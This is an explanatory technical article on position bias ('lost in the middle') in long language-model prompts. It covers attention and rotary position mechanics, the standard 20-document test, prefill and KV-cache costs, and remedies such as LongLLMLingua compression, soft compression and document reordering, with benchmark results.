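# Remedies for position bias in long prompts: prompt compression, attention changes and their cost

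## Position bias, how it is measured, and what a long prompt costs to process

Position bias is a change in a language model's accuracy caused only by where the relevant text appears in the prompt. With the same question and the same documents, a model may answer correctly when the useful document comes first and wrongly when it comes tenth. In the best-known form, called "lost in the middle", the model uses text in the middle of a long prompt less well than text at either end. Position bias matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system fetches documents and a program pastes them into the prompt along with the question. The program usually cannot identify which document holds the answer, so it cannot put that document where the model would use it best.

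### How a model processes a prompt

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector. Most of the arithmetic in a layer processes each token separately. Attention is the only step that passes information between tokens.

The modern form of attention dates from 2017, when Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. For every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes that token's query and multiplies it with the key of each token in the text (a dot product, which gives one number, large when the two vectors point the same way). A function called softmax turns these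 match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights. In one line,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a key. Each layer runs several such computations, or heads, side by side. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and ends by asking for Curie's birthplace. At the last token of the question, some head can put a large weight on "Warsaw", and the information in that token then flows into the answer.

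Models that write text one token at a time add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The attention layer sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. If the documents come before the question, the model therefore has to encode them without taking the question into account.

The dot product itself is blind to position, since a key gives the same match with a query wherever in the text it stands. Most current models supply the missing information through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE splits every query and every key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position: at position i, the turn is i·g, where g is a fixed speed for that pair.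 Take a query at position i and a key at position j. Let φ be the angle between their arrows before any turning, and let a be the product of the arrows' lengths. After the turn the angle has become φ + i·g − j·g, and the pair contributes

a · cos(φ + (i − j)·g)

to the match score. The whole score is the sum of such terms over all pairs. In matrix notation, with R for the rotation by one position, (Rⁱq)ᵀ(Rʲk) = qᵀRʲ⁻ⁱk. The two positions enter only through the distance i − j. The research group EleutherAI explains the point by imagining a shift of both tokens by the same amount: both arrows turn equally, the angle between them stays the same, and so does the score. A query at position 110 matches a key at position 100 exactly as the same query at 5,110 would match the same key at 5,100.

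The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest moves one radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest moves about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token and takes about 63,000 tokens. Su and colleagues listed as one of RoPE's advantages that the link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, but this is only a tendency. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved that for any query and any distance there is a key whose match peaks at exactly that distance. They also found attention heads in Google's Gemma 7B that use RoPE to pick out the token just before the current one.

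Position bias is usually explained by the opposing effects of these two mechanisms. According to *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the causal mask generally favours early text, while RoPE generally favours text near the point where the model is writing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived the same opposition mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, though in their small trained networks the full lost-in-the-middle pattern appeared only when the training data also favoured the beginning and end.

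### The standard test

Measuring position bias requires moving the relevant text while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed a test for this in *Lost in the Middle*, and later work on remedies has reused it, often with the same questions. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer that annotators had located in a Wikipedia paragraph. Every prompt contained a short instruction, then 10, 20 or 30 documents, then the question. The documents were Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, and exactly one of them, the gold document, contained the answer. The rest were distractors. To make these hard, Liu and colleagues used the passages that a retrieval system ranked as most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained an accepted answer. A question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics would therefore come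 with other passages about physicists and prizes.

Liu and colleagues then moved the gold document to different positions among the distractors and recorded the accuracy at each one. They counted an output as correct if it contained any accepted answer. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026) note in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?* that this crude rule gives credit to an output that mentions the right name only to deny it. But the rule is equally crude at every position, and the test compares accuracy between positions. Liu and colleagues also ran each model with no documents ("closed-book") and with only the gold document ("oracle"), which gives a rough floor and ceiling for accuracy.

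Position spread measures the size of the bias. It is the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst accuracy as the gold document moves through the prompt. Liu and colleagues proposed comparing the best and worst cases to judge whether a model uses its whole prompt reliably.

The position spread is of little use without the accuracies behind it, as an invented example shows. A model answers 80% of questions correctly with the gold document first, 60% with it in the middle and 70% with it last, so its spread is 80 − 60 = 20 points. One remedy changes the accuracies to 74, 72 and 73%, which reduces the spread to 2 points and raises the average from 70% to 73%. A second remedy gives 60, 58 and 59%. The spread is again 2 points, but only because accuracy fell sharply at the first and last positions, so no user would want this remedy. A third gives 60, 70 and 80%. The middle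 is no longer the weakest position, but the spread is still 20 points because accuracy is now lowest when the gold document comes first.

Comparisons between papers are also affected by how many positions and questions each test uses. A test with seven positions tends to find a larger spread than a test with three, since each extra position could produce a new best or worst accuracy. Sampling noise also pushes the spread above zero, even for a model with no position bias. At an accuracy near 55%, the standard error of each accuracy is about one point with 2,655 questions and a little over two with 500, so a 3-point spread from a small test may be only noise.

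### The result of 2023

With 20 documents in the prompt, which came to about 2,950 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the four main models that Liu and colleagues tested gave these accuracies:

| Model | Gold document 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (OpenAI) | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B (open) | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 |
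| MPT-30B-Instruct (open) | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 (Anthropic) | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 |

The paper is best known for its GPT-3.5-Turbo results. Accuracy was high when the gold document came first, fell as it moved toward the middle of the prompt, and partly recovered near the end. At its lowest, accuracy was below the 56.1% the model scored from memory, with no documents at all. The model scored 88.3% when given only the gold document, so it could use the document, but surrounding it with nineteen distractors removed that benefit at the worst positions, even though the answer was always in the prompt.

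People who cite the paper tend to forget the other rows, which are less dramatic. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct had shallow U-shaped curves, four or five points deep. LongChat-13B did best at the front of the prompt and hardly recovered at the end. In a further run on Meta's Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version did better only at the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did better at both ends. Position bias therefore takes different shapes in different models, and lost in the middle is one of them.

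Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the U-shaped curve. To check whether the models trusted the first documents more because they had learned that search results come in order of relevance, they shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly at the very start and rose slightly in the middle and at the end, but the curve remained U-shaped. To check whether the distractors were too convincing, they replaced them with random Wikipedia passages. All the models scored higher but still did worse in the middle. A longer context window, the maximum prompt length that a model accepts, made no difference either, as GPT-3.5-Turbo and its 16,000-token version gave almost identical curves on prompts that fitted both.

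Liu and colleagues also built a test with hardly any language in it. The prompt held 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner, which required only an exact match. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs. Its score rose to 100% when the wanted identifier was placed before the data as well as after it, which let the data tokens attend to it despite the causal mask. Repeating the question in the same way around real documents changed little, so not knowing the question in advance cannot fully explain the errors on that task.

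These measurements are of models from 2023 and are included as historical background, but Zehle and Aßenmacher also found position bias, in differing shapes, in the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B.

### What a long prompt costs

The same paper tested GPT-4 on only 500 questions because, according to a footnote, running it through all the experiments would have cost upwards of $6,000. In tests where the prompt held whatever a search system had returned, with no guarantee of a gold document, going from 20 documents to 50 made the prompt roughly two and a half times as long. This raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo by about 1.5 points and that of Claude-1.3 by about 1 point. Any remedy for position bias has to account for the computation that every token requires.

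A model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, before it generates the first token of the answer. In decoding, it generates the rest one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. When the prompt is long, prefill accounts for most of the wait for the first word.

Part of the prefill work grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, because the model multiplies every token's vector by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, counts one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations per token for a model with N weights.

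Attention is different because it works on pairs of tokens. Under the causal mask, the first token's query is matched with one key, the second with two, and the nth with n, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 matches. Each head in each layer therefore makes 500,500 matches for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens, about four times as many. Li, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, that better software processes each match more efficiently. With ordinary dense attention, however, the total work still grows quadratically with prompt length.

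During prefill each layer also stores the key and the value of every token in memory, in what is called the key-value cache, or KV cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens it to "a private notebook" that gains one entry per token and that the model rereads in full at every step of decoding. With the cache, the model computes only the new token's own query, key and value, and the computation for that token's attention grows in proportion to the length of the text so far instead of its square. The drawback is the memory the cache takes up. Li and colleagues calculate that a model built like Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters needs 320 KiB per token (2 vectors, key and value, × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes). A single user's request with a prompt of 128,000 tokens then takes about 40 GiB, half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre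 chip.

The cache can also be reused across prompts that begin with the same text. Because of the causal mask, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the cache entries for the shared beginning are identical. A server can keep those entries after the first request and prefill only the part of the next prompt that does not match, as *Vesta* (2026) describes. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) gives fixed system instructions and worked examples as typical text to keep in this way. If a company puts the same 10,000-token manual in front of every 50-token question, then once the manual is cached, the server runs 50 tokens through the weights instead of 10,050 and computes about 1% of the query-key matches.

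In this ordinary form of caching, however, the shared text must be at the start of the prompt and match token for token. Changing the third document, or swapping it with the fourth, makes the cache useless from that point on. A remedy that reorders or trims the prompt for each question therefore loses much of the saving.

How much does a shorter prompt save when nothing is in the cache? *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) has the figures for a large case, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, on a prompt of one million tokens. The linear part is 2 × 405 billion × 1 million operations. For the quadratic part, each of the 126 layers needs 2 × (1 million)² × 16,384 operations, once the causal mask has halved the count. Halving the prompt halves the linear part and quarters the quadratic part. The table gives the result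 in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations, with the same sums for a prompt of 4,000 tokens, close to the size that Liu and colleagues used:

| Prompt length | Linear part | Quadratic part | Total | Saved by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tokens | 810 | 4,129 | 4,939 | |
| 500,000 tokens | 405 | 1,032 | 1,437 | 71% |
| 4,000 tokens | 3.24 | 0.07 | 3.31 | |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1.64 | just over 50% |

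At a million tokens attention dominates, and halving the prompt removes almost three quarters of the work. At 4,000 tokens attention accounts for 2% of the total, and halving the prompt saves barely more than the half expected from the linear part alone. For this model the two parts are equal at about 196,000 tokens. Attention's quadratic term hardly matters for a prompt of a few thousand tokens on a model of this size, although papers on long prompts often open with it. The table counts only prefill arithmetic. It leaves out decoding, where a shorter prompt also means a smaller cache to reread at every step, and the work of shortening the prompt.

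Four kinds of remedy compete. The first shortens or reorders the prompt before the model processes it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose such a method in *LongLLMLingua* to reduce both cost and position bias. The second rescales the position signals inside a trained model, the third uses extra computation on each query, and the fourth changes the training or the architecture. Their advocates disagree about how much computation each one takes, whether it removes the bias or only moves it to another part of the prompt, and whether position is the underlying problem at all.

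## The case for shortening and reordering the prompt

Prompt compression addresses position bias by removing most of the text in which a useful document could get lost. Its supporters argue that most of a retrieval prompt is irrelevant to the question and makes the answer worse, so removing it should both save computation and improve accuracy. Jiang and colleagues at Microsoft built LongLLMLingua on this argument in 2023. They ranked documents by relevance and found that accuracy fell as they included more of the lower-ranked ones.

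The method also assumes that a small language model can find the text relevant to a question, even if it could not answer the question well. The small model sorts the text using little compute, and the large model processes only what remains.

### How LongLLMLingua compresses a prompt

LongLLMLingua extends LLMLingua, an earlier method from the same group. LLMLingua runs a small model over the prompt and deletes the tokens that are easy to predict, on the theory that they carry little information. Selective-Context, another 2023 method, similarly deletes predictable words and phrases. Neither method takes proper account of the question when choosing what to delete. This is a serious handicap when the prompt contains nineteen distractors, because an unusual surname in an irrelevant passage may be as hard to predict as the answer, and as likely to be kept.

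LongLLMLingua brings in the question twice, first to choose documents and then to choose tokens within them. To score document k, the small model (Llama-2-7B-Chat in the main experiments) processes the document and then estimates the probability of each token of the question:

r_k = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(qᵢ | document k)

Here q₁ to q_N are the tokens of the question plus a fixed sentence that follows it, "We can get the answer to this question in the given documents". The score is the average negative log probability that the small model gives these tokens after reading a document, so a lower score means a better match. If the model typically gives the tokens a probability of 0.5 after one document and 0.1 after another, the scores are 0.69 and 2.30, and the first document is the better match. (The paper's text describes keeping the documents with higher scores, but the minus sign in the formula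 gives relevant documents low scores.) The program drops the worst-matching documents until the prompt is about twice its target length.

Jiang and colleagues score each document by how probable the question is given that document. They also tried the reverse, scoring by how probable the document is given the question, but this did far worse. Most words in a document are unrelated to the question even when the document contains the answer, and their probabilities outweigh those of the few words that matter.

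The second stage scores each token xᵢ in the surviving documents by its contrastive perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the contrast is between predicting the token without the question and with it:

sᵢ = perplexity(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) − perplexity(xᵢ | question, x₍<ᵢ₎)

where x₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before xᵢ. In practice the calculation uses logarithms, so the score amounts to log [p(xᵢ | question, x₍<ᵢ₎) / p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)]. Suppose the question asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and the word "Physics" in a document's title has a probability of 0.1 without the question and 0.8 with it. Its score is log 8, or about 2.1. A rare surname in an unrelated passage might have a probability of 0.001 either way. It scores zero, and LongLLMLingua can delete it, whereas LLMLingua would keep it for its rarity. By Bayes' theorem the same ratio gives the factor by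 which the token raises the probability of the question, so both stages rest on one idea.

Putting the question before the documents and running LLMLingua as before would make it more likely to delete relevant words, because LLMLingua deletes words that are easy to predict and the question makes relevant words easier to predict.

A third component decides how many tokens each document may keep. LLMLingua applies one rate to all of them. LongLLMLingua gives the better-ranked documents more:

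share kept = τ + 0.3 × (1 − 2 × rank / K)

where τ is the base share, K is the number of surviving documents, and the best document has rank 0. The program cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. Take four documents of 100 tokens each and a base share of one half:

| Rank | Calculation | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 65 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 | 50 |
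| 3 | 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 | 35 |

The best document keeps more than twice as much as the worst. The total is 230 tokens, compared with 200 at a flat rate, because the ranks start at zero and the bonuses outweigh the penalties.

The program can then sort the remaining documents by score, best first. Jiang and colleagues chose this order because GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the document containing the answer was at the start.

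The last step repairs parts of the answer that compression damaged. Deleting tokens can leave a name or a date in pieces, which the main model tends to copy into its answer. In one test at 30x compression, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "Wilhelmrad", which was what remained of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In another, at 4x, it gave the year a television show returned as "209" instead of "2019". The repair program finds the parts of the answer that also occur in the compressed prompt and replaces each one with the shortest matching span from the original prompt. This works only for text that the model copies, so it can't correct a result calculated from a damaged number.

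### The results of 2023

Jiang and colleagues used the 20-document test of Liu and colleagues. For the 4x compression results, they left out the reordering step, so the gold document keeps its place relative to the other documents that remain.

| Model and prompt | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, full prompt | 75.7% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 4x | 75.0% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 74.7% |
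| LongChat-13B, full prompt | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| LongChat-13B, about 4x | 68.7% | 60.5% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 61.3% |

Compression cut the GPT-3.5-Turbo prompt from 2,946 tokens to 748 and raised accuracy by 17 points when the gold document was in tenth place. With compression, accuracy was well above the model's no-document score of 56.1% at every position. The cost of a thousand questions fell from $4.60 to $1.30. Compression improved accuracy where position bias had lowered it, but made no improvement when the gold document already came first.

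LongChat-13B gained much less, three to six points at the later positions. Even GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed well below the 88.3% it scored with the gold document alone. Either the compressor sometimes removed the answer, or the remaining distractors still caused errors, or both.

With reordering, the gold document's original position matters only when documents have tied scores, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.5% at 4x compression. The paper's best-known figure, a gain of "21.4%", is the difference in percentage points between this score and the 54.1% for the full prompt with the gold document in tenth place, the worst position. The gain comes from compression and reordering together.

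Which of the components matters? Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time at 2x compression, again without reordering. Averaging their figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo over the five positions gives:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.4% |
| Without the fixed sentence after the question | 71.6% |
| Without the repair of names | 71.4% |
| GPT-2 in place of Llama-2-7B as the small model | 70.9% |
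| Token scores that ignore the question | 70.7% |
| The same budget for every document | 70.0% |
| Documents ranked by SBERT, a standard text-similarity model | 68.0% |
| Documents ranked by their probability given the question | 52.9% |
| Documents ranked without the question | 40.5% |

Most of the components add one or two points each, but choosing documents without regard to the question lowers the score by 32 points, to well below what the model scores with no documents. Document choice also matters most at 4x compression. Dropping whole documents by their score, without deleting individual tokens, raised the average for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 61.1% on the full prompt to 69.7%, and the whole of LongLLMLingua reached 72.8%. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from picking the right documents, which any good search system already tries to do. Contrastive perplexity, the most elaborate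 part of the method, is a smaller improvement.

Results from compressors that ignore the question confirm that a shorter prompt doesn't help if the compressor keeps the wrong text. At 4x compression, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 23.5% to 30.0% on prompts from LLMLingua and 19.5% to 43.8% on prompts from Selective-Context, depending on the position of the gold document. It would have scored higher with the question alone.

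Outside this test, the gains were uneven. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, LongLLMLingua raised the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) from 45.8 to 51.2 at 2.3x compression. On LongBench, a mixed collection of long-prompt tasks, the average rose from 44.0 to 48.3 at about 6x, but summarisation scores rose by less than a point while scores on artificial retrieval tasks rose by fifteen. On ZeroSCROLLS, another mixed collection, the average rose only from 32.5 to 32.7. These results broadly fit the theory that compression can raise accuracy when the answer sits in a small part of the prompt but helps much less when the whole text matters.

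### Whether newer models still benefit

These results are out of date. Distractors in the prompt easily misled GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat-13B, so removing them improved the answers substantially. Tests from 2026 mostly confirm that compression saves tokens, but they give much less support to the claim that it also improves answers.

The paper *IterCOMP* (2026) ran LongLLMLingua on three sets of multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts from different documents:

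| Question set | Full documents, F1 | LongLLMLingua, F1 | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.9 | 19.7 | about 5x |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 36.8 | 34.8 | 2x |
| HotpotQA | 43.6 | 46.5 | about 4x |

That is roughly equal performance with a fifth to a half of the tokens. Selective-Context lost seven to fifteen points on the same sets. LongLLMLingua did worse in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), which tested it on multi-document questions with three newer models. On Gemma-3-12B, judged accuracy fell from 65% at about 1.5x compression to 36% at 4x. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 48% to 52% over the same range. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 66 or 67 questions, which would give each a standard error of about six points, so only the fall on Gemma is too large to attribute to chance.

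By far the harshest result comes from Byun, Poth and colleagues (2026), in *UniCoRn*, a benchmark for compressors from researchers at Emory University and the AI company Cohere. Its first part has 100 questions of ten types, each with a text assembled to expose one weakness, such as evidence split between two distant places or a misleading passage on the same topic. A current model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered from the compressed text, and a second model marked the answers. Most of the compressors worked at close to 4x:

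| Compressor | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| None (full text) | 0.89 |
| Comp-H | 0.80 |
| Semantic Highlight | 0.79 |
| OpenProvence | 0.78 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.30 |
| Keyword matching | 0.22 |
| LongLLMLingua | 0.15 |

LongLLMLingua came last, behind a program that merely keeps passages sharing words with the question, even though it deleted less text than any of the others (about 3x compression). This probably doesn't refute the 2023 results. Each question in this part of the benchmark comes with a single document, so the stage that contributed most in 2023, choosing documents, has little or nothing to choose from. The benchmark mainly tests token deletion, and there the score of 0.15 is very poor. A text with two thirds of its tokens missing is hard to use, especially when the answer is a figure in a table.

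The three leading compressors still take the question into account, but they learned to do so from examples instead of relying on a small model's perplexity. Byun and colleagues' own compressor, Comp-H, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that processes the question and a document together. It gives each token a relevance score and the document a ranking score. A larger model created its training data by marking which sentences and table rows were relevant to each question. Comp-H therefore learned to keep or drop whole sentences and rows, which leaves the text readable.

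Even so, the full text beat all the compressors on average. The clearest exception was summarisation, where several compressors did better than the full text. *Telegraph English* (2026), which rewrites prose in a terse symbolic notation, found that the original text did best for every model and task it tested, followed by the rewritten version and then LLMLingua-2 at two settings. One error occurred on a question about whether a deadline was in calendar days or business days, because the notation had shortened 30 calendar days to "30D".

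A denser prompt gives better answers only when the irrelevant text does more damage than the compressor. This was easily the case for GPT-3.5-Turbo with nineteen hard distractors. It usually isn't for a 2026 model given one document on the right subject, and a user who compresses such a document is trading some accuracy for a lower bill.

The accuracy lost to compression is hard to know in advance, because some texts can be shortened more than others without harming the answer. In *PoC*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this uncertainty the main barrier to wider use of compression. Their method lets the user set a minimum quality, such as 90% of the score on the full text, instead of a compression ratio. A small predictor estimates answer quality at 18 ratios, narrows the range and tries 18 more, then passes the strongest compression ratio predicted to meet the minimum to an ordinary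 compressor. The prediction takes about 1.5 milliseconds. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a predictor that used features of each text gave an average F1 of 67.5 over the range of ratios, compared with 49.2 for one that applied the same expected loss to every text.

There is little newer evidence on position bias in particular. *Perception Compressor* (2024) used the same 20-document test with the gold document at the same five positions. The 2026 compressor studies described here instead group their scores by dataset or question type, so they show how much compression reduces accuracy overall but not whether it still evens out the differences between positions.

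### Compressing text into vectors

All these methods use hard compression, which shortens the prompt but leaves it as text that any model can process. Soft compression replaces the text with a much smaller number of vectors. At 16x compression, a 512-token passage becomes 32 vectors, which the main model receives as if they were ordinary tokens.

Gist tokens are an early method of prompt compression. The developer adds a few new tokens after a text and trains the model with a changed attention mask, so that later tokens can attend to the gist tokens but not to the text before them. The model must therefore learn to store what it needs from the text in the gist tokens, whose keys and values then replace the text in the cache. An in-context autoencoder gets a similar result with two models. An encoder, usually a lightly retrained copy of the main model, processes the text followed by memory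 tokens. The main model receives the encoder's output at the memory tokens in place of the text. The training objective is for the main model to reproduce the original text from these vectors.

Soft methods compress the prompt into vectors that the model must learn to use. As Zhao and colleagues point out, these methods all require training together with the main model, which rules them out for closed models that users can only reach through a company's API. LongLLMLingua, by contrast, worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo without access to its weights.

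Soft methods can reach compression ratios at which deleting words would leave the text unreadable. *CLaRa* (2025) reports that its soft compressor beat LLMLingua-2 by an average of 5.4% on questions about Wikipedia when using the five documents a search returned, and by 17.3% when the five were guaranteed to include the right one. LLMLingua-2 is a weak baseline, though, because it compresses without seeing the question.

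Byun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a soft compressor, Comp-S, from the same base model and on the same data as Comp-H, and using the same model to answer the questions. Comp-S scored 0.51 on the 100 questions, against 0.80 for Comp-H. Some of the gap must come from the compression ratio, which was 16x for Comp-S and 4x for Comp-H. Comp-S was better at summaries (0.75 against 0.45) but much worse on multi-hop questions (0.03 against 0.52). In a larger test with realistic collections of documents, the model answered 7% of questions about tables in financial reports with Comp-S and 41% with Comp-H. The vectors seem to preserve the general meaning of a text but lose its details.

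One explanation is that many soft compressors try to preserve the entire document. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that this goal conflicts with answering questions. The encoder learns to store everything the main model would need to reproduce the document, regardless of what the user wants to know. LLMLingua also compresses without regard to the question, and the proposed remedy in both cases is to use the question to choose what to keep.

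Soft compression can also be sensitive to position, because the compressed vectors need position numbers and the way these are assigned can affect the results. *Beyond Position Bias* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of assigning them in an existing compressor at 16x. With Qwen3-4B as the main model, the better numbering raised the share of exactly correct answers from 40.0% to 45.8%. With Llama-3.2-1B the gain was under two points. The paper's own method, SeCo, adds no special tokens. It selects the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the question and merges each of the others into the selected token it fits best, regardless of where the two are in the text. With Llama-3.2-1B at 16x, SeCo got 53.5% of answers exactly right, against 42.1% for the next best method. With Qwen3-4B its average lead was smaller, and it was clearly behind on NaturalQuestions, the source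 of the questions in the 20-document test. Tang and colleagues use "position bias" to mean a weakness in how the compressor arranges its output. They did not move a gold document through the prompt, so their results do not show that SeCo makes the original position of the answer irrelevant.

### Reordering the documents

A program can reorder the documents in a prompt without compressing or removing any of them. Once each document has a score, this takes almost no computation, although it invalidates the cache. Reordering helps only if the scores estimate relevance well and the most relevant documents go in the positions the model uses best.

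The benefit of reordering depends on the relevance score, because a bad score puts the wrong documents in the best positions. Jiang and colleagues sorted the documents by several relevance scores and compared the results with the average over the five original positions. At 2x compression, with some documents dropped whole and the rest left intact, sorting by LongLLMLingua's score raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 68.4% to 74.3%. At 4x, sorting by BM25, a classic formula based on shared words, lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 36.3%.

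The gain was also smaller on tasks not designed to expose position bias. Reordering added 2 points of F1 on MuSiQue and 0.3 points on LongBench.

The second requirement is hard to meet because models favour different positions. Hutter, Rau and colleagues, in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, moved a gold document through prompts of five and ten documents. With five documents and hard distractors, Llama-2-7B lost about 12% when the gold document moved from first place to last, while Mixtral-8x7B gained about 7%. Putting the best document first would therefore help Llama and hurt Mixtral. Some systems try to avoid this choice by placing the best documents at both ends and the worst in the middle, but that suits only models with a U-shaped curve. When Jiang and colleagues tried a standard tool that reorders documents this way, using OpenAI's relevance scores, it gained 2.7 points at 2x compression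 and lost 0.6 at 4x compression.

*Attention Basin* (ACL 2026) reports that models tend to attend more to the first and last documents in a list than to those between, and it introduces AttnRank, which measures this pattern for each model instead of guessing it. AttnRank runs a model on a small set of sample prompts and records how much attention each position receives. In every later prompt, it puts the documents that the search system ranked highest into the positions with the most attention. This takes one short calibration per model and a sort per prompt, with no training and no extra pass through the model. Attention Sorting, an older method, does need extra passes because it judges each document by the attention it receives in the actual prompt. *Attention Basin* reports that AttnRank improved results on multi-hop questions and on tasks with worked examples in the prompt, across ten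 models.

A profile of this kind is reliable only if a model does best at the same positions from one task to the next. Results from Hutter and colleagues cast some doubt on this. Llama-2-7B did best at the start of the prompt on NaturalQuestions, but in the middle on HotpotQA with five documents. Its bias toward the start almost vanished when the distractors were random instead of hard.

The strongest evidence against reordering comes from prompts built the way a real system builds them. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, first measured which positions each of four models favoured, much as one would for AttnRank but using accuracy instead of attention. They then took the top five passages from an actual search, so that a prompt might contain several relevant passages or none, and arranged them in different ways:

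| Model | Best first | Best last | Random | Best in favoured positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from random order. Tailoring the order to the model gained at most 0.7 points over shuffling, and for two of the models it did slightly worse. "Best first", the order that LongLLMLingua uses, scored lowest or tied for lowest with every model. The differences are small, but *OpenDecoder* (2026) also found that reversing the usual order, to put the best document next to the question, worked better when training a model to cope with poor search results.

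Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to distractors. A search system ranks passages by how relevant they appear, and the most misleading passages appear very relevant. They counted a passage as a hard distractor if it did not contain the answer but a model shown only that passage would answer from it with a probability above 80%. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten results of the embedding-based searches included at least one hard distractor, and better search systems returned more of them. Moving the top-ranked passages into the favoured positions therefore moves hard distractors there along with the answers.

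An advocate of reordering can fairly object that a prompt of five passages is too short for position to matter much. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved a single relevant passage among weak distractors, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B varied only between 79.0% and 82.7%. Perfect placement would have beaten random placement by only about 2.4 points. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) likewise found that models drew about equally on all positions when short prompts contained shuffled documents, and it gives the shortness of the prompts as a likely reason. Better placement could have helped GPT-3.5-Turbo far more when its prompt contained 20 documents. Relevance is also not the only sensible basis for ordering passages. OP-RAG, which *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) lists among the systems that rearrange prompts, improved its answers by keeping passages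 in their original order in the source document.

The same experiments suggest that removing text can help more than reordering it. Adding one hard distractor to the five-passage prompts lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by an average of six or seven points, more than the difference between the best and worst positions for the relevant passage. A filter that deleted such distractors would help more than any reordering, but they are difficult to filter out because they are, by definition, passages that a language model mistakes for the answer, and most compressors use a language model to select what to keep.

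## The case for rescaling position signals inside a trained model

A second group of remedies changes the position signals inside the model and leaves the text of the prompt alone. Supporters argue that a trained model usually holds the information it needs, wherever it appears in the prompt, but that the position signals distort the model's access to it. If so, correcting the signals should recover the lost accuracy without retraining the model and without the risk that compression will delete the answer.

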